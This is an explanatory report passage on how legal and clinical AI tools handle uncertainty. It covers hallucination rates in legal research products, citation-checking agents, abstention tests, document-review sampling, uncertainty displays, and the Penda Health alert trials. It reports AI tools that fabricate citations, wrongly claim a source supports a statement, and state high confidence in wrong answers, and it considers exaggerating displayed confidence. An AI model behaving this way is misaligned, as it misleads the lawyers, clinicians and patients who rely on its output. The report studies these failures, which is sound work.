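LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which is true if it means only that the links work. Magesh and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Between March and May 2024, they put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools. They had published the questions and their plan beforehand so that they couldn't pick questions with striking results. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted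 Research on 33%. GPT-4, working without a legal database, did worse than all three.

Of the two tools that hallucinated on 17% of questions, Lexis+ AI gave incomplete answers (refusals or answers without citations) to 18% of all questions and Ask Practical Law AI to 62%. Among the complete answers, about one in five of Lexis+ AI's was hallucinated, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave each answer more chances to contain an error.

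Some of the errors closely resemble the one in the invented citation case. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights in the digital content of an online game, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. It also reported that an appeals court had found a federal statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Both mistakes came after the tool had retrieved a real and relevant judgment.

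These figures are out of date because the products have changed. A participant in the interview study *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem more recently, saying that a research tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might cite a case that doesn't support its answer. This is one person's experience and doesn't provide an error rate.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial tools on a different task, answering 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while the team's own research tool, STARA, got 83%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions.

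STARA's score rose to 92% after the researchers corrected the answer key. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor had compiled the key over several months and had missed real provisions in some states. But the researchers looked for such mistakes only where STARA disagreed with the key, so the 92% isn't comparable with the commercial scores. They also had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw's tool, which accepted only 300 characters. The results are a reason to be cautious about using these tools to survey state law, but they don't show whether the earlier rates of 17% to 33% have fallen.

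Fabrication hasn't declined steadily either. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations pointed to no real case or gave the wrong case name. The share fell to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so lawyers have more citations to check and each is harder to check.

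### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could do the checking. They planted errors in half of 1,000 passages from real appeal briefs filed before language models were widely used. They added 300 statements of court holdings written by language models, most of which were wrong. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. GPT-5 ran in the researchers' own agent software, which kept a written record of whether each citation, quotation and stated holding was correct, hallucinated or still pending. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's product Claude Code. Both models have since been superseded.

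| Type of error | Share found by GPT-5 | Share found by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name doesn't match the citation | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 found every citation to a nonexistent case but missed about one in six misstated holdings. Page numbers were hard to check, partly because free sources often lack them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

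Claude raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5, although it looks worse in the table. For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 found 84 and raised about 120 false alarms, while Claude found 63 and raised about 20. Errors were unusually common in the test, affecting about one citation in four. In text with a tenth as many errors, GPT-5 would find about eight and still raise about 120 false alarms. False alarms waste little time for a lawyer who has to read every cited case anyway, but they could take up hours for a court clerk who uses the tool to screen filings.

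Some false alarms occurred because the models treated a citation's absence from the database as proof of fabrication. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 25% and Claude 11%. A checker therefore needs a third result, "could not verify", alongside "correct" and "wrong". GPT-5 abstained on 33 of these citations by marking them as pending, which is useful because the lawyer then knows which ones to look up by hand.

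Full briefs would probably be harder to check than these passages. The passages had a median of two citations, and GPT-5 still reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations. Planted errors may also differ from those in real drafts. However, the agents also found more than ten mistakes that people had made when writing the briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for "Plyler v. Doe".

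### When the right holding is missing

These agents took many steps to check a single passage. Demir tested whether decision models, which return a probability for each listed option, could provide a much cheaper check. He used CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions built from US court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short statement of what the cited case held. Each CaseHOLD question leaves out that statement, and the model must pick it from five holdings. The four wrong options are similarly worded holdings from other cases.

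Demir ran all 5,314 test questions in their original form and again with a sixth option, "none", for when no holding fits. In the second version, he replaced the correct holding in 1,670 questions with a similar one from another case, which made "none" the right answer. The other 3,644 questions kept the correct holding, so choosing "none" was a mistake.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on the original questions | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
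|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
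| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions where none was right. Jev, the most cautious decision model, did so in 30%. Accuracy on the original questions did not reliably predict these errors. Gemini and pplx-decider both scored about 88% on those questions, but pplx-decider picked a wrong holding much more often when the right one was missing.

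Jev was more cautious than Gemini but made only slightly fewer wrong citations overall. It made about 130 fewer wrong picks when no holding on the list was right, but it chose the wrong holding more often when the right one was there. Calculated from the published percentages, the totals across the whole test are about 960 wrong citations for Jev and 990 for Gemini. Jev also abstained unnecessarily about 800 more times than Gemini.

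A decision model does have one practical advantage, in that a developer can set a threshold on its probability for "none". This probability separated questions with and without a correct holding fairly well (AUROC 0.73 to 0.89). pplx-decider scored highest, although its own choices were rarely cautious. When its threshold was set to match Gemini's rate of unnecessary abstention, it recognised 57.7% of the questions with no correct holding. Gemini recognised 62.2%, and none of the four decision models beat it at that rate.

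Generative models can also state a confidence score. In a pilot on 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the questions where none was right, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91. Its calibration error was 29 points, compared with 7 and 8 for two decision models on the same questions. But rejecting every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 cut its wrong picks to about the level that a decision model's check achieved. The score therefore ranked answers well enough to be useful, provided the developer had labelled cases to set the threshold.

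### Combining two models

Demir tried three ways of pairing a decision model with a generative one:

- *Veto*: the system accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability for "none" is above a threshold.
- *Agreement gate*: the system accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option, and sends the rest to a person.
- *Decision model first*: the decision model answers if its highest probability passes a threshold. Otherwise the generative model answers.

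The first two are meant to catch errors, while the third mainly saves money. Demir chose the thresholds using 30% of the questions and measured the results on the other 3,720.

To compare the policies, he gave each wrong citation a cost of $k$ and each unnecessary review a cost of 1:

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{wrong citations} + \text{unnecessary reviews}.$$

The weight $k$ corresponds to the ratio of error cost to deferral cost in the earlier threshold rule. The table applies this weight to Gemini alone and to Gemini with pplx-decider as an agreement gate.

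| Per 100 questions | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost at $k=1$ | Cost at $k=5$ | Cost at $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Gemini with the gate | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |

The gate halved the wrong citations and added about 1% to the computing cost, while the share of correct outcomes barely changed. The gate is worth using only if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review ($k > 1.1$). At $k=5$, some combination was best for every pair of models tested. At $k=10$, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

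The lawyer would have more questions to review than the table suggests, because Demir counted a review as unnecessary only if the correct holding was on the list. When it was missing and the system declined to cite anything, Demir counted the outcome as correct, though the lawyer would still have to find an authority elsewhere. With the gate, the system would give no citation for at least a third of the questions. That share depends on how often the correct holding is missing, which Demir set at 31% and nobody has measured in practice.

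Nobody has measured $k$ for legal research either. If an unnecessary review takes the 12 minutes allowed earlier for reading a judgment, $k=10$ means treating a wrong citation as equivalent to two hours of a lawyer's time. That is too high for an error the lawyer catches when reading the case, and far too low for one that reaches a judge. A firm could reasonably use a small $k$ for early research and a much larger one for a final check before filing.

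Firms that can't send client material to outside services might run such a check on their own computers. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to copy Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions. Training took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor. The copy was as accurate as Jev and better calibrated. A version trained instead on the correct answers made about as many wrong citations but abstained unnecessarily on 7% of the answerable questions rather than 25%. Copying Jev therefore makes sense mainly for firms without labelled examples.

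All these results come from a single-author preprint about one multiple-choice task in US case law. The generative models were mostly small and cheap, and used little or no step-by-step reasoning. The biggest difference from real citation checking is that the models never saw the cited judgment, so they had to infer from the citing passage which holding belonged there. A citation checker can compare the proposition with the judgment itself. Some models had also already learned about the cases. Given only a case's citation, Gemini chose the right holding in 74% of a 406-question sample. But replacing the names and citations with fictitious ones lowered the models' accuracy by at most 5.7 points, so they seem to have relied mostly on the passage.

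### Sorting a document collection

In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and files. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from these labels and scores the rest. The lawyers then choose a cut-off score. People usually read the documents above it, and the party discards those below it unread.

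*Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the process finds, and *precision* is the share of selected documents that are relevant. Reviewers can measure precision from the selected documents, but they have to sample the discarded documents to estimate recall, because it depends on how many relevant ones were missed.

Suppose the process has found 9,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 others. Lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 discards and find 15 relevant ones. The estimates are then

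$$\text{missed} = 100{,}000 \times \frac{15}{1{,}500} = 1{,}000, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 1{,}000} = 90\%.$$

Because of sampling error, finding 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 is compatible at 95% confidence with roughly 560 to 1,640 missed documents, or recall between about 85% and 94%. The estimate also depends on how accurately the reviewers judge the sample. If it contained 20 relevant documents and they recognised only 15, the true recall would be about 87%.

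A party could instead report that only 1% of the documents it discarded were relevant, which sounds better than 90% recall but is much less informative. If the process had found 1,000 relevant documents instead of 9,000, the same 1% would mean that it had missed half of all the relevant documents.

The sample also helps lawyers decide whether to move the cut-off. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring discards contain 600 of the 1,000 missed documents. Reading them would raise recall from 90% to 96%. At 50 documents an hour, this would take 200 hours, or 20 minutes for each relevant document found. That might be worthwhile in a large fraud case but excessive in a small contract dispute. But recall gives every document equal weight, so it doesn't show whether the 400 still missing include an email that would decide the case.

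Courts came to accept this method gradually. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack published a paper arguing that technology-assisted review can find more of the relevant documents, with less effort, than people reading everything. A federal court in New York approved its use the next year in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. By 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, the same judge treated it as settled that a party may choose to use the method. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), he declined to force it on a party that preferred keyword searches. According to Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, courts accepted the method because it was reliable in a way the parties could measure on labelled samples. A party's duty is to make a reasonable search, so perfect recall was never required.

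Some newer tools use a language model in place of the trained classifier. Lawyers describe in writing what counts as relevant, and the model reads each document and assigns it to a category such as relevant, borderline or not relevant. The borderline category works like deferral, because people can read those documents themselves. A validation sample from each category shows whether that is worth the effort, as in this invented collection of 110,000 documents:

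| Model's category | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 8,000 | 450 of 500 | 7,200 |
| Borderline | 6,000 | 100 of 500 | 1,200 |
| Not relevant | 96,000 | 10 of 2,000 | 480 |

If the party discards the borderline documents, recall is 7,200 out of 8,880, or 81%. If people read all 6,000 of them and find the 1,200 that are relevant, recall rises to 95%. The lawyers have to weight each sample by the size of its category, because pooling the three samples without weights would give an estimate that 19% of the collection is relevant, when the correct estimate is 8%.

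Older classifiers' track record doesn't show that a language model will do as well, but the same sampling test works for both because it requires only the final category of each document. The lawyers have to draw the validation sample after they finish writing the model's instructions. If they then revise the instructions to fix mistakes found in that sample, they need a new one, just as a developer does after changing a threshold.

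### Why a sample can't clear a brief

Williams gives three reasons why measurement works for document review: the collection is fixed, people can establish the right answers for a sample of documents at reasonable cost, and the standard is a rate. A brief written by a language model differs on all three. Each brief is a new text, checking it properly can take as much work as writing it, and one fabricated citation in a filing is a different kind of failure from a 5% miss rate in document review.

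If a brief has 30 citations and one is false, a lawyer who checks ten at random has a two-in-three chance of missing it. In document review, a random sample can show that the review missed about 1,000 relevant documents without identifying them, and the parties can decide whether that is acceptable. But an estimate that a brief contains about one false citation does not help a lawyer who has to sign it, because a single false citation can bring a sanction.

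Checking every citation in a brief won't reveal an authority that the brief should have cited but didn't. Williams notes that nothing in the text points to such an omission, and that finding it means redoing the research. In document review, the missed items are among the discarded documents. The equivalent for a brief is all the law that the tool didn't cite, and so little of it is relevant that a random sample would be useless. A second search by a different method would catch some omissions, but it couldn't show that none remain.

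Williams's stronger claim, that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, seems to go too far. A firm could sample citations from several hundred past drafts, estimate how often its tool misstates a holding, and use the result to choose between products or decide which kinds of citation need the closest reading. That average wouldn't justify skipping the check on the next brief, because even a low error rate can leave a substantial chance of at least one error among 30 citations.

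## Showing uncertainty to the person who decides

A lawyer who has to read every cited judgment can still use a score to decide which ones need the closest reading, but only if it's clear what the score measures. A "62%" beside a citation might be the chance that the model read the judgment correctly, or a rating of how much weight the judgment carries. Displays often merge three messages:

- how likely the model is to be right
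- how strong the underlying evidence is
- how serious a mistake would be

A single number or colour cannot convey how likely the advice is to be right, how strong the evidence behind it is, and how much harm a mistake could do, because these can differ widely. In the chest-pain case, the advice to discharge may have only a 62% chance of being right even if large studies support the guideline behind it, and a mistake could kill the patient.

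| Format | What the reader learns | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | How likely the output is to be right, if the score is calibrated | Which part is doubtful, and why |
| Hedged wording | Roughly how sure the model is | How much doubt "probably" stands for |
| Highlighted passages | Which words or claims are doubtful | Whether the unmarked text is safe |
| List of alternatives | What else the answer might be | How likely each option is, unless the list includes probabilities |
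| Source links | Where to check the claim | Whether the source supports it |
| Coloured alert | How urgently to look | Whether the alert is right |

Highlighting would suit the citation case, because the software could mark the words "the court held" and leave the case name unmarked. But readers may assume that anything unmarked has been checked. Links can create the same false confidence, as they may have done for some physicians in the dermatology experiment.

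### Evidence certainty and model confidence

Systems that draft clinical guidelines are well suited to reporting the strength of the evidence separately from the reliability of the model. Quicker, built by Li and others, searches for studies and drafts a recommendation in 20 to 40 minutes. It applies GRADE, a method that guideline panels use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. In their commentary on Quicker, *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) propose that it report both the GRADE certainty for each critical outcome and the model's confidence that it extracted and combined the studies correctly.

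Zhang and Fu argue that low model confidence, rather than weak evidence alone, should trigger deferral to a person. If the only evidence for a drug is one small study that the model reads without difficulty, evidence certainty is low but model confidence is high. Having a person reread the study won't strengthen the evidence, and the panel may still have to make a recommendation. If several large trials exist but repeated runs of the model extract different death rates from them, the evidence may be strong, but someone needs to check the numbers.

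The evidence rating and the confidence score are hard to keep separate because the model also produces the rating. Quicker once classified a randomised trial as an observational study. Under the traditional GRADE approach, observational evidence starts at low certainty, so a panel could see "low certainty" because the model misread a study. The confidence score would have to cover the rating as well as the extracted numbers, of which only about 72% were correct in Quicker's own evaluation. Zhang and Fu suggest testing the score against repeated runs, disagreement between models, or the judgements of past guideline panels. They had no access to Quicker and haven't tested any of their proposals.

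A legal tool could make the same separation. It could report 98% confidence that a paragraph of a judgment supports the proposition, and note separately that the judgment comes from another state and isn't binding.

In medicine, readers can also confuse both of these percentages with the patient's own risk. A validated calculator might put a frail cancer patient's risk of surgical complications at 30%. In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) note that a language model's confidence in its explanation can't validate that figure. A high risk also doesn't show that the patient should avoid surgery, since the outlook without it may be worse.

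### How wording and length change trust

The easiest way to show doubt is to write it into the answer. In the study described earlier, readers were much worse than the models' internal probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then tested whether better wording could narrow this gap. They showed another 179 people explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of expressed certainty with three lengths. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

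More certain wording and longer explanations both raised readers' confidence in the answers. Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the models' internal probabilities, using cautious wording for low values and assured wording for high ones. Readers' confidence came closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The improvement depends on having an internal score worth passing on. It may also be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. A tool that is right 95% of the time would give readers far fewer answers to doubt.

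Whether a hedge is written in the first person may matter too. In a 2024 experiment with medical questions, Sunnie Kim and others found that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. This is an older result about laypeople. A doctor who reads hundreds of such sentences a week might soon stop noticing them.

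### What clinicians do with wrong advice

To judge whether a display helps, researchers need to know what the user would have decided without the advice. Barone and colleagues propose definitions based on the user's decisions before and after seeing the advice. *Overreliance* means starting with an acceptable decision, accepting inappropriate advice, and ending with an unacceptable decision. *Underreliance* means starting with an unacceptable decision and failing to use a correction the advice offered.

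Under these definitions, the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues had 48 opportunities for overreliance, in which the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians changed their answer in 17 of them, which gives an overreliance rate of about 35% if they all switched to the assistant's answer. The share of advice that physicians accept doesn't measure overreliance, because it counts good and bad advice together.

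Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce experts' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A good product would make fewer errors, but radiologists might also trust it more.

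*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared display formats. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan.

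| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first option, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.

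Radiologists who saw a list of alternatives followed wrong first options most often, even though such a list should remind doctors that the first option may be wrong. Length can't fully explain this, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers 189. Perhaps a ranked list makes it look as if someone has already weighed the alternatives.

The comparison is less reliable than it seems, though, because the radiologists faced different errors in each format. GPT-4 was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. Some of its benefit may have come from more accurate diagnoses rather than the way they were presented. The result is still a reason to test any shortlist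 on doctors, including the conformal sets described earlier.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased outputs markedly reduced this gain.

Clinicians don't always copy the software's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The paper calls this compelling evidence that the doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content. The result could also mean that the doctors made little use of the chatbot, or that the classifier was too weak to detect a modest influence.

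### Coloured alerts at Penda Health

Penda Health uses an alert tool called AI Consult for daily care in its clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the patients see *clinical officers*, who train for about three years and often work without a doctor nearby. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, GPT-4o checks the notes in the background and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, and the officer can open the alert or ignore it. A red pop-up interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it before continuing.

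The colours show how serious a concern is, not how likely the model is to be right. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes red alerts as cases with "high probability or severity of harm". A missing blood pressure reading triggers a red alert, and the model can detect the omission with near certainty. A 10% probability of meningitis might reasonably trigger one too. Both alerts are the same colour, although the officer should fill in the missing reading and investigate the possible meningitis.

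Severity is also hard to judge from incomplete notes. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

Penda set the boundaries between colours with definitions and examples in the model's instructions, and adjusted them after trials with staff. Early versions showed red too often when the patient's history had gaps, so Penda relaxed that rule to keep officers from ignoring the alerts. Penda added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

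That tick can give false comfort. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits, and Korom and colleagues compared their findings with the last colour that the tool assigned to each part of the visit:

| Last colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
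| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours ranked visits sensibly for diagnosis and treatment but were useless for tests. Reviewers judged that about one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error. The reviewers often disagreed, so these rates are rough.

### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

In the 2025 quality-improvement study, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The reviewing physicians, who didn't know which group a visit came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its staff were co-authors.

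The alerts did little at first. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, and in both groups 35 to 40% of visits ended with at least one unresolved red alert. Penda then made the software faster, coached its clinicians and showed each of them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. During the first month, before most of these changes, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

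*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that followed, from April to July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it.

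The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), but after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

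The raw and adjusted figures probably show opposite effects because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, treated 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 8.6% of the others. If failures were more common in the clinics where the tool group was concentrated, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

A tool can improve documented care without measurably changing patient outcomes. Most of the patients had infections or fevers, and many such illnesses clear up even after imperfect treatment. Suppose the tool prevents treatment errors in 7 of every 100 visits, as in the 2025 study, and one such error in 50 leads to treatment failure within two weeks. Among 4,693 patients, the tool would prevent about seven failures. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 14 failures. The trial had enough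 patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but not a change this small. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Fuller notes may also explain part of the improvement. The reviewers in both studies saw only the written records, and the tool prompts officers to write more. An officer who documented a visit more fully but treated the patient the same way could have received better ratings. Unlike the main phase of the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so the tool's effect on care may have been weaker.

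Neither study found a significant difference in patient outcomes. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it said on a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better.

Underreliance seems to have been the larger problem in the trial, in sharp contrast to the mammogram experiment. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' decision to follow or disregard it justified in only 284 cases. However, an officer in the room may know things that aren't in the notes, such as which drugs are in stock.

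Neither study tests whether showing the model's confidence would help. Every officer with access to the tool saw the same kind of colours and advice, so the results can't separate the effect of the colour from that of the text. A useful trial would randomly assign officers to see either the current alert or one that also shows how likely the concern is to be correct. It could measure how often officers respond appropriately to alerts, which is much easier to study than treatment failure. Detecting a rise from 28% to 35% would take about 700 alerts in each group, and more once the analysis allows for each officer handling many alerts.

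### Testing uncertainty methods on people

Researchers who develop confidence scores rarely run trials of this kind. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) examined 40 methods whose stated purpose was to help users decide when to trust a language model. Of the 22 tests used in at least two of the papers on these methods, 15 were multiple-choice, and only two had a realistic task, realistic questions and enough difficulty to challenge people. By their assessment, none involved decisions with serious consequences. Two of the 22 used medical questions, but these came from exams, where a wrong answer from a model harms no one.

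Devic and colleagues want researchers to compare people given no AI advice, people given advice alone, and people given advice with a measure of its uncertainty. Comparing the last two groups shows whether the uncertainty display adds anything. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that it will. Devic and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made better decisions with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice.

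This could happen if people move only part of the way towards the software's estimate. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%, the correct figure is 80%, and the doctor always settles halfway between their own estimate and the software's. The doctor ends up at 65% if the software displays the correct figure, but at 72.5%, which is closer to the truth, if it displays an exaggerated 95%. A colleague who accepts the exaggerated figure, however, would end up at 95%. Deliberately exaggerating confidence therefore seems a bad idea in a product whose users respond to it in different ways, even if it improves the average decision.

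Devic and colleagues argue against developing the methods on simple benchmarks first, even though human studies are slow and expensive. They note that work on explaining AI decisions took this route, and researchers later found that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. They also cite a hospital sepsis-detection system that clinicians trusted so little they tried to minimise its role.

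Benchmarks can still eliminate scores that barely separate right answers from wrong ones, so that only a few need testing with clinicians or lawyers. They are also more informative when only software uses the score, for example to choose which cases to defer. The critique by Devic and colleagues explicitly excludes fully autonomous systems.

### Uncertainty that professionals should discuss

Even a well-tested display can put a number on something that shouldn't have one, such as a doctor's uncertainty about whether to document possible domestic abuse. Delacroix and colleagues would let the profession decide how to word such doubts.

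Zhang and Fu's proposal for guideline tools would separate statements about what the studies show from choices about what to recommend. The software could score its reading of the studies, while a human panel weighed benefits, harms, costs, fairness and patients' preferences. In the surgical example, the software could report the risk of complications and ask whether the patient cares most about living longer or staying at home. Barone and colleagues insist that the patient confirm any such preference, since no one can infer it from age or frailty.

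It is hard to decide which questions belong in the discussion. A developer could label an answer "contested" because the model performs badly on it, and nobody could then count the answer as an error. In the citation case, the tool should score whether the paragraph records the court's reasoning, and lawyers should be able to check that score. Setting out the best authority on each side would help more than a score when the question is how far that reasoning extends.

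## What surveys recommend and what deployed products do

Research surveys recommend that software measure its uncertainty and act on it. The products lawyers and clinicians use rely mostly on source links, fixed rules and human checking, and their vendors say little publicly about confidence scores. Technical obstacles explain part of this gap, but the shortage of checked outcomes and the vendors' incentives probably explain more.

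### A guide written for developers

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang and colleagues, includes a practitioner's guide that matches design patterns to kinds of task. Part of the guide is for people who train models, and four of its patterns are for people who build on an existing model.

For hard tasks where accuracy matters most, the guide recommends *confidence-weighted ensembling*. The software runs the model several times and weights each answer by the confidence in the reasoning behind it. Suppose five runs on the chest-pain case produce three drafts for discharge, with confidences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and two for admission, with 0.9 each. Discharge wins a plain vote by three to two, but admission wins the weighted vote by 1.8 to 1.6. The simplest version, CISC, takes its weights from the average token probability of the whole chain of reasoning. The guide instead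 recommends CER, which scores only the critical steps, so a minor slip elsewhere matters less. CER requires the developer to work out which steps are critical.

A well-calibrated score can be useless for such a vote. If a score gives 90% to every run on easy questions and 50% to every run on hard ones, and those percentages of the answers are right, the score is perfectly calibrated, but all runs on the same question get equal weight. Weighted voting needs what the survey calls *within-question discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers to a single question from wrong ones. Deferral requires comparing scores across patients, so a developer who chose a score because it improved the vote would have to test it again before using it to decide which patients a doctor sees.

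For tasks of mixed difficulty, the guide recommends spending extra computation only when the model's uncertainty is high. UnCert-CoT, a method for writing code, checks uncertainty at points such as the start of a new line and switches on step-by-step reasoning if it is high. MUR tracks uncertainty across the whole chain of reasoning and, according to the survey, cuts computation by over 50% while improving accuracy. Zhang and colleagues warn that the threshold often has to be tuned for each field, and note that semantic entropy is often more stable than the probability of a single token. But measuring semantic entropy requires generating several answers before the software can decide whether to reason further. If careful reasoning takes five times as much computation as a quick answer, sampling ten quick answers takes twice as much as reasoning carefully about every question.

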